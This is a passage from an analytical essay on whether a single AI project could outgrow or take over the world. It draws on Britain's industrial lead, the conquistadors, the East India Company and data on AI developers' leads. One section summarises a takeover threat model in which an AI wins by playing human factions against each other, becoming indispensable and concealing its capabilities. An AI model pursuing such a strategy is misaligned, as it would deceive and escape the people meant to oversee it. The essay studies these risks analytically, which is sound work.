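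The early farmers' success was not permanent either. About 5,000 years ago, herders from the steppe north of the Black Sea began spreading across Europe, and within roughly a thousand years their ancestry had reached most of it. In Scandinavia, the existing farmers contributed less than 15% of the ancestry of the people who followed. Allentoft and colleagues note that Denmark went through two large population replacements within about a thousand years. The first farmers there kept their position for little more than the time the farming economy took to double once.

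### Britain and the rest of Europe

Hanson cites Britain as an example, saying it started the industrial transition but "did not gain much relative to the rest of Western Europe". Angus Maddison's estimates of income per head, in 1990 dollars, fit this claim fairly well. The Maddison Project has since revised many of them, so small differences deserve little weight.

| Year | Britain | Western Europe, including Britain | China | India |
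|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1700 | 1,250 | 1,000 | 600 | 550 |
| 1820 | 1,710 | 1,200 | 600 | 530 |
| 1870 | 3,190 | 1,960 | 530 | 530 |
| 1913 | 4,920 | 3,460 | 550 | 670 |

Britain was already about 25% richer than the Western European average in 1700 and about 63% richer in 1870, so its income rose by only about 30% relative to that average. Its lead fell to 42% by 1913 and had almost disappeared by 1973. Between 1700 and 1913, Western European income rose nearly fourfold relative to China's and nearly threefold relative to India's.

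Manufacturing shows a bigger change. The economic historian Paul Bairoch estimated each region's share of world manufacturing output in a 1982 paper:

| Share of world manufacturing | 1750 | 1800 | 1830 | 1860 | 1880 | 1900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 2% | 4% | 10% | 20% | 23% | 19% |
| Rest of Europe, including Russia | 21% | 24% | 25% | 33% | 38% | 44% |
| United States | under 1% | 1% | 2% | 7% | 15% | 24% |
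| China and India | 57% | 53% | 47% | 28% | 15% | 8% |

Britain's share of world manufacturing output grew about twelvefold between 1750 and 1880. Asia's share fell over this period, while the rest of Europe's did not. Some of Asia's fall reflects growth in world output, but Bairoch's figures also imply that Indian manufacturing fell by around 70% in absolute terms between 1750 and 1900. The early Asian figures are rough, though no plausible error would reverse the trend.

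How long Britain led the world in manufacturing depends on the measure. Its total output was the largest only from about 1860, when it passed China, to about 1890, when the United States passed it. Its output per head was the highest from at least 1800 until shortly after 1900. By Hanson's fitted curve, world product doubled about once during the shorter lead and about two and a half times during the longer one. His usual figure of 15 years per doubling would give two doublings and nearly seven, but world product grew more slowly than that in the nineteenth century.

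These are long leads for such a modest gain over the neighbours. Britain's two and a half doublings of output would have put it ahead by a factor of more than five if other countries' output had stayed constant, but they were growing too. Britain restricted the emigration of skilled workers until 1824 and exports of machinery until 1843, but in 1789 Samuel Slater took his knowledge of British spinning machines to the United States and built copies there. Belgium, France and the German states were soon industrializing as well.

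If the economy doubled every month, leads of the same one to three doublings would last one to three months. But Britain's history gives no evidence that copying could speed up that much.

### Europe and the regions it conquered

European countries also gained land. In *The Tools of Empire*, the historian Daniel Headrick puts the share of the world's land under European control at 35% in 1800 and 84% in 1914. The later figure must include former colonies that people of European descent still governed, because the Americas make up more than a quarter of the world's land and most of their countries were independent by then. It therefore overstates how much land European governments ruled.

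Most of the land in the first 35% changed hands before factories mattered, so industry does not explain most of that share. Industry had a larger role in the later expansion. Headrick argues that steamboats, quinine and fast-firing rifles made it cheap to conquer regions that Europeans had found too costly or too deadly to enter. However, part of that later increase came from settlers occupying land in North America and Australia that European states had long claimed.

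Conquest also affected which countries could copy industrial methods. Japan kept its independence, imported foreign machines and teachers after 1868, and industrialized within a few decades. India had a large textile industry and extensive contact with Britain, but its government answered to London and could not protect its manufacturers as the United States and Germany did. Economic historians disagree about how much this held India back. Still, the contrast suggests that the spread of knowledge depends partly on power, whereas Hanson treats it as a limit on power.

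### Small forces that conquered large empires

Everything so far assumes that a group takes over by outgrowing others. In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, a talk based on his earlier writing, the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo rejects this as too simple. He criticizes the view that a would-be conqueror needs more power than everyone else combined, and so must either start out enormous or grow much faster than the rest of the world for a while. He offers three counterexamples from the early sixteenth century, long before the industrial revolution.

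Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor in 1532 with fewer than 170 men. Afonso de Albuquerque, usually with around a thousand European soldiers, seized a string of ports that gave Portugal a hold on trade across the Indian Ocean. None of them had an economy behind him nearly large enough to overwhelm his opponents through greater resources.

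Kokotajlo thinks technology partly explains the conquests, but doubts that it was enough. He thinks that if Cortés had given his weapons to 500 local warriors, trained them and gone home, they would probably not have conquered Mexico. He guesses that the conquerors were also better at strategy and diplomacy because they had practice. Pizarro could learn from what Cortés had done, and the Portuguese had spent about a century building forts and taking ports around Africa. An AI might likewise win with only a moderate advantage in technology and cunning.

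The most common reply was that the conquests were mostly due to disease. Smallpox reached the Aztec capital in 1520, between Cortés's first entry into the city and the siege that destroyed it. An epidemic had probably killed the previous Inca emperor before Pizarro arrived, setting off a civil war over the succession. Kokotajlo answered that disease did not help Afonso. He also thought that it could have reduced Native American strength by 90% at most, so a force that could conquer a region 10,000 times its size with the help of disease could still conquer one 1,000 times its size without it.

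This arithmetic is too simple. A state that loses most of its people may also lose its chain of command, its tax collectors and its agreed successor, and become far more than ten times weaker. But most of the population loss in the Americas came after the conquests, so the states that Cortés and Pizarro faced had not yet lost close to 90% of their people. Disease was clearly important, but Cortés entered the capital and took its ruler hostage before the epidemic began.

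Local allies are a better objection to the claim that 500 men beat an empire. By the final siege, about 98% of Cortés's army was native. The Tlaxcalans and others had their own reasons for wanting the Aztecs gone, and are unlikely to have seen themselves as a tool of the Spanish. Kokotajlo counts recruiting them as part of how the takeover worked. If he is right, an AI could take over without robot soldiers by advising one human faction against another and gradually becoming indispensable to the winner.

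Other critics thought he had underrated the technology. Steel armour and horses gave the Spanish an immense advantage in open battle, and the Incas did better once they had some experience of cavalry. Afonso's opponents had technology closer to his own, but he took ports and sea routes rather than whole empires.

These cases weaken the assumption that a takeover requires a large lead in output, but they are less useful for estimating how likely a takeover is. Kokotajlo chose them because they succeeded, although he points out that three such successes from one part of Europe within a few decades are unlikely to be luck. The victims also knew almost nothing about the invaders. Pizarro had heard how Mexico fell, but the Inca emperor apparently had not. Governments and rival companies today follow AI projects closely, so a project could surprise them only by concealing what its systems could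 do.

### The comparison that fits an AI project

Hanson's pattern looks mild when Britain is compared with its neighbours, but severe when Europe is compared with the people it conquered. The result also depends on the size of the group considered. No inventor of a spinning machine or steam engine took over Britain. Some became rich, but many did not, and competitors copied all of them.

Hanson reasonably treats Western Europe as a single unit, but this makes the comparison easy to adjust afterwards. Wherever a group pulled far ahead, one can say that the others were not part of the same unit. Using the comparison to forecast requires deciding in advance who belongs to the unit.

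A firm embedded in world trade can still seize a country. Britain traded with Bengal for generations before ruling it, at first through a private business, the East India Company. In 1757 the company defeated the ruler of Bengal at Plassey, after Robert Clive had persuaded the commander of the opposing army to change sides. The company received about £2.5 million and later gained the right to collect Bengal's taxes.

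The East India Company took over Bengal, where the government was divided and the company could offer one faction the throne, but it did not take over Britain. At home it depended on a state that could tax it, rewrite its charter and eventually abolish it. Parliament began to regulate the company in 1773, and the Crown took over its Indian territories in 1858.

An AI project today is closer to the East India Company in Britain than to the company in Bengal. It needs chips and electricity from other firms, its staff can leave for competitors, and its home government has an army. The British case is therefore the right starting point for asking whether one project will outgrow its rivals. It would no longer fit if the project stopped needing those suppliers and workers, or if it could win over part of the government meant to restrain it.

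People disagree largely about whether this dependence will last. Hanson expects AI projects to go on needing the rest of the economy as they grow, as British firms did. Yudkowsky expects a self-improving AI to need it less and less, until its relations with everyone else resemble Europe's with the Aztecs. The disagreement cannot be settled from past growth rates, because no British manufacturer could replace its suppliers, customers and employees with copies of its own machines.

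Hanson mainly compares competitors with one another, but people who own no AI could do badly even if dozens of projects remained evenly matched. A reader of *Outside View of Singularity* made this point about jobs, arguing that workers displaced by industrial machines could find other work, whereas AI might leave them only a few openings. India's weavers may be a closer precedent for people who own no AI than Britain's neighbours are.

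The Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho thinks the outcome depends on policy. He warns that without measures such as competition policy and changes to political institutions, AI may bring no takeoff in growth, and the inequality that emerges would "dwarf anything experienced to date". There is some support for his view in nineteenth-century history. Britain's neighbours caught up with the help of governments that could raise tariffs, fund railways and defend their borders, while Bengal had lost its own government before the factories arrived.

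## How long AI developers keep a lead

Britain had the world's highest manufacturing output per head for about a century, whereas today's AI developers keep their leads for weeks or months. Hanson's argument depends on leads being short, so that nobody grows alone for long, and on developers continuing to rely on the wider economy. There is now evidence on both points, but it comes from a world economy that still grows by about 3% a year. No new growth mode has begun, so Hanson's claim about how one would spread is untested.

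### Leads among the top companies

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, combines more than 50 benchmarks into a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In July 2026, Epoch analyzed how long each model had kept the top score. OpenAI's GPT-4 led for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it in February 2024. Between then and June 2026, 17 models took first place. They held it for a median of about seven weeks, and none kept it for 100 days.

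Many of those changes were a company overtaking itself. A later table from Epoch AI lists each model's developer and release date, which makes it possible to work out how long each company led:

| Company in the lead | From | Days |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 14 March 2023 | 352 |
| Anthropic | 29 February 2024 | 40 |
| OpenAI | 9 April 2024 | 72 |
| Anthropic | 20 June 2024 | 84 |
| OpenAI | 12 September 2024 | 200 |
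| Google | 31 March 2025 | 16 |
| OpenAI | 16 April 2025 | 216 |
| Google | 18 November 2025 | 23 |
| OpenAI | 11 December 2025 | 180 |
| Anthropic | 9 June 2026 | still leading when the table ends |

OpenAI was ahead for about 80% of the time between the release of Claude 3 Opus and June 2026, so the lead was much more stable than a median of seven weeks suggests. OpenAI's record fits one of the factors on Hanson's 2008 list, that winning one round may make it easier to win the next.

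But OpenAI never got far ahead. Ten of its reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, each set a new record on the index. According to the same table, a rival matched each one within 42 to 216 days, with a median of 108 days.

The margins are also small. Claude Fable 5 took the lead in June 2026 with 162.5 points against 161.7 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, and each score is uncertain by about three points either way. The scores also change slightly whenever Epoch updates the index. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro led for two weeks in early 2026 in one earlier edition, but never led in the later table. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that by late October, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place, with Google's Gemini 4 Argon close behind.

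### How far behind the followers are

Open-weight models show how quickly a capability becomes available to everyone, because anyone can download and run them. Luke Emberson and Jack Edwards of Epoch AI measured how far these models trailed the best closed ones between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day, they took the best open model and found the last date on which no closed model had been significantly better. The average gap was four months, up from three months between January 2023 and October 2025.

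The four-month estimate favors the open models. Emberson and Edwards repeatedly resampled the benchmark results and counted an open model as caught up if it had the higher score in at least 5% of the samples. When they required it to have the higher score outright, the gap grew to six months. The average difference in score was eight points, which is nearly seven months of progress at the best score's recent rate of about 14 points a year. Open models also tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them more heavily to the public ones.

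A newer model gives a similar result. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 157.3 in July 2026. The best closed models had passed that level on 5 March, a little over four months earlier. Epoch AI found that Chinese models in general had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), estimates that the best open models are four to seven months behind the frontier in hacking skills, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks, each attempted five times. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu, did about as well on these as closed models released four months before it. The seven-month figure comes from a simulated 32-step attack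 on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. AISI considers this weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of this kind.

The gap may not have kept shrinking. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that Zhipu's newer GLM-5.3 scored as well as the best closed models had six or seven months earlier. That figure is based on Epoch's own cyber index, so it isn't directly comparable with AISI's.

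Estimates of how long a lead lasts can depend on the test used. Stanford HAI (2025) reported that the best closed model's advantage over the best open model on Chatbot Arena, where users vote on which of two answers is better, fell from 8.0% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. Someone looking only at that figure might have expected the gap to disappear within months. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, warn against using any fixed set of benchmarks to compare models over time, since every benchmark belongs to a particular era. They also argue that test scores miss a change in how useful open models are. In their view, nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1, the open model that drew wide attention in January 2025, whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding jobs that made Anthropic rich.

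One objection to Hanson is that a company could keep its AI on its own servers and reveal only what the AI produces. The leading companies already do this, and others still match their results within months. Some of these followers may be learning from the leaders' outputs, and others may be finding the same methods independently.

### What four months would be worth

The head-start formula, 2^(L/D), converts a lag (L) into growth once the doubling time (D) is known. World product took 19 years to double after 2000. Spending on data centres has grown much faster. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the capital spending of the largest cloud companies had quadrupled since GPT-4's release, which is a doubling roughly every year and a half. The table applies both rates to the measured lags, along with the one-month doubling time at the slow end of Hanson's forecast:

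| Measured lag | Output doubles every 19 years | Every 18 months | Every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 weeks (a model's median time at the top) | 0.5% growth | 6% | 3-fold |
| 3.5 months (median for a rival to match an OpenAI record) | 1% | 15% | 12-fold |
| 4 months (open models) | 1.2% | 17% | 16-fold |
| 7 months (open models, longest cyber lag) | 2% | 31% | 128-fold |

At today's growth rates, a four-month lead gives the leader a gain of only 1.2%, as Hanson would expect. If the leader doubled in size every month, it would grow 16-fold over the same four months. Rivals would have to catch up in about half a day to keep its gain to 1.2%.

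A 16-fold gain would take a company from $50 billion in annual revenue to $800 billion, which is under 1% of today's world product and not necessarily enough for a takeover. But if the company grew this way for a full year before rivals caught up, it would produce more than the whole world does now. The outcome therefore depends on whether rivals' lag shrinks as growth speeds up.

The formula also treats a lag in test scores as a lag in starting the new growth mode. A rival that matches the leader's scores four months later might still lack the chips to do the same amount of work. And a four-month lead in test scores may bring the leader no economic advantage if its customers are slow to use the better model.

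### Chips, power, money and customers

Hanson expected mutual dependence to limit what a leader could do alone, and AI companies depend on others for almost everything. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing power from cloud companies. The cloud companies buy chips from Nvidia or design their own, and one Taiwanese firm, TSMC, makes nearly all of the most advanced chips. The data centres need power stations and grid connections. Outside investors pay for much of the expansion because they expect customers to pay for it later.

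A developer that wanted to double its output every month would need its suppliers to speed up, or would have to get far more out of the chips it already had. Data centre spending that doubles every year and a half grows by only 17% in four months. To increase output 16-fold in that time, as monthly doubling requires, the developer would have to become nearly 14 times as efficient. Yudkowsky expected most of the gains to come from better software, so he would consider this possible, but nobody has demonstrated anything like it.

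Computing power is also scarce. Epoch's June newsletter reported that demand for tokens, the chunks of text that models read and write, appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them. Hanson's point about opportunity cost therefore applies to the computing time companies spend on their own research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that the median researcher's use of AI agents came to $2,400 a day at list prices in October 2026, up 62% in a month. At the 90th percentile it was $23,000. OpenAI evidently thinks this much internal use is worthwhile, as Shulman predicted a project with cheap artificial researchers would.

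Dependence on other companies restrains some AI developers less than others. Google designs its own AI chips, owns its data centres and can pay for new ones from its advertising business, so it relies on outsiders less than OpenAI or Anthropic does. But it still needs TSMC to make the chips, and it needs electricity and advertisers. Suppliers also sell to several competing developers, which helps those behind the leader keep up.

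### Leads that the rankings miss

Public rankings include only models that outsiders can test. Emberson and Edwards warn that their figures may understate the gap, because the leading companies don't always release their best models.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview is an example. Anthropic announced it in April 2026 as the first model able to build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish without help, and gave it only to selected organizations that defend computer systems. AISI said its improvement in cyber ability was among the largest it had seen. But the model doesn't appear in Epoch's table, where OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro leads from 23 April until Anthropic's next record in June. So Anthropic may have had the better model for some of that time.

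Restricting access did not keep the ability rare for long. About five months after the announcement, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in Anthropic's report *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* that GLM-5.3, which anyone could download, also had strong capabilities for building such attacks. The five months don't include the time Anthropic must have had its own model before the announcement.

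OpenAI has published perplexity figures that cover its unreleased work. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so a lower number is better. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi describes a huge improvement between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2 and a further gap between GPT-6.2 and the next internal model. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that the figures would give competitors a clearer picture of where the company stood. However, the figures are weak evidence of OpenAI's lead because other companies have unreleased models too. Perplexity also covers only the first stage of training, and scores from different companies are hard to compare.

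Withholding models hides a lead only if the leader withholds them for longer than its rivals do. Suppose the leader's public releases are four months ahead of its rivals'. If every company waits three months before releasing a model, the real lead is still four months. If only the leader waits, the real lead is seven months. With a doubling time of one month, the leader would then grow 128-fold over the length of its lead, rather than 16-fold.

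### AI that does AI research

Yudkowsky expected the leader's own AI to speed up its research, so that its lead would grow. OpenAI now publishes figures on how much AI contributes to its research. Between March and October 2026, the estimated share of tasks its agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that would take four to eight hours. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. OpenAI says humans are "still central" to AI development.

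These are a company's estimates about its own products, but some outside evidence points in the same direction. Epoch AI examined contributions to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The share of working days on which contributors merged code that represented a very large amount of effort rose from about 2% to 8% in the year to mid-2026.

If agents finished half the work instantly and people took as long as before over the rest, research would go twice as fast. The speedup is smaller in practice because agents take time and people have to check their work. OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. Presumably they thought the remaining 60% could do as much with agents as the full team could without them, which would make each person about two thirds more productive.

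Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, interprets OpenAI's data more sceptically. Forecasters often track the length of task that AI can complete reliably, measured by how long a person would need. Naam found that the length of task OpenAI's agents could complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than well-known forecasts implied. He argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, while real research is messier. His finding is compatible with OpenAI's rising success rates, since agents can improve quickly and still fall short of a very steep forecast.

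Faster research widens a lead only if rivals don't speed up too. Suppose a company is four months ahead and its AI doubles the speed of its research. If its rival speeds up by the same amount, the rival can do those four months of work in two, so the lead shrinks to two months. Hanson assumed leads would behave this way. But if the rival stays at its old speed, then after a year the leader has done two years' worth of work and the rival one, so the gap has grown from four months of work to 16.

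The leading companies currently sell their coding agents to almost anyone, including people at competing firms, and the open alternatives are only months behind. That keeps the situation closer to Hanson's scenario. It would move towards Yudkowsky's if a company kept its best research agent for itself and that agent was much better than anything on sale. We can't tell from OpenAI's figures whether this would lead to runaway growth, because they don't measure whether each gain in research speed makes the next one easier.

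### How Hanson and Yudkowsky have read the progress since 2008

Neither man changed his mind about the main question. In 2014 Hanson reviewed *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book on the dangers of advanced AI, in a post called "I Still Don't Get Foom". "Foom" is a nickname for a sudden takeoff. Hanson complained that Bostrom had mostly assumed, with little argument, that a single project could come to outperform the rest of the world.

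Hanson and Yudkowsky argued again in October 2017 about AlphaGo Zero, a program from Google's DeepMind that learned Go by playing against itself, without studying any human games. After three days of training, it won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. In "AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate", Yudkowsky counted this as evidence for his side because a fairly simple and general design had overtaken centuries of accumulated human knowledge of the game, whereas Hanson had expected progress to need many separate insights.

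Hanson replied in "What Evidence in AlphaGo Zero?" that computer science already had many simple, general tools that outperform people, such as methods for sorting lists or fitting lines to data. None had come close to producing human-level AI. He welcomed AlphaGo Zero as another such tool but doubted it was the last one needed, or close to the last.

Language models have since made Hanson's reply look weaker, because one general design now writes, programs and solves mathematical problems. In 2021 Yudkowsky remarked that deep learning had advanced and generalized much faster and earlier in the 2010s than he had argued to Hanson. He took this as a warning that events could be more extreme than the cases he felt sure of. But this progress also counts partly against him, since AI advanced this far without rewriting itself, which he had thought would be the source of sudden progress. He remained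 confident that an AI well above the level of the mathematician John von Neumann would improve itself explosively, but was less sure about anything below that. Today's short leads therefore don't refute him, because they come from systems that may not have reached his threshold.

In March 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT, Hanson argued in "AI Risk, Again" that a takeover still required too many unlikely things to happen together. One system would have to find a far better way to improve itself than anyone else had, and the method would have to work across many kinds of task. The system's owners would also have to miss what was happening while its goals came to conflict with theirs.

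Neither man's preferred route to machine intelligence came first, since today's systems are not emulations of human brains and programmers did not write their abilities by hand. The record supports Hanson's view of how easily designs would spread. Researchers at Google published the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2017, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it. The leading companies have since become more secretive. OpenAI did not disclose the size of GPT-4 or how it had trained the model, but Anthropic still overtook OpenAI within a year.
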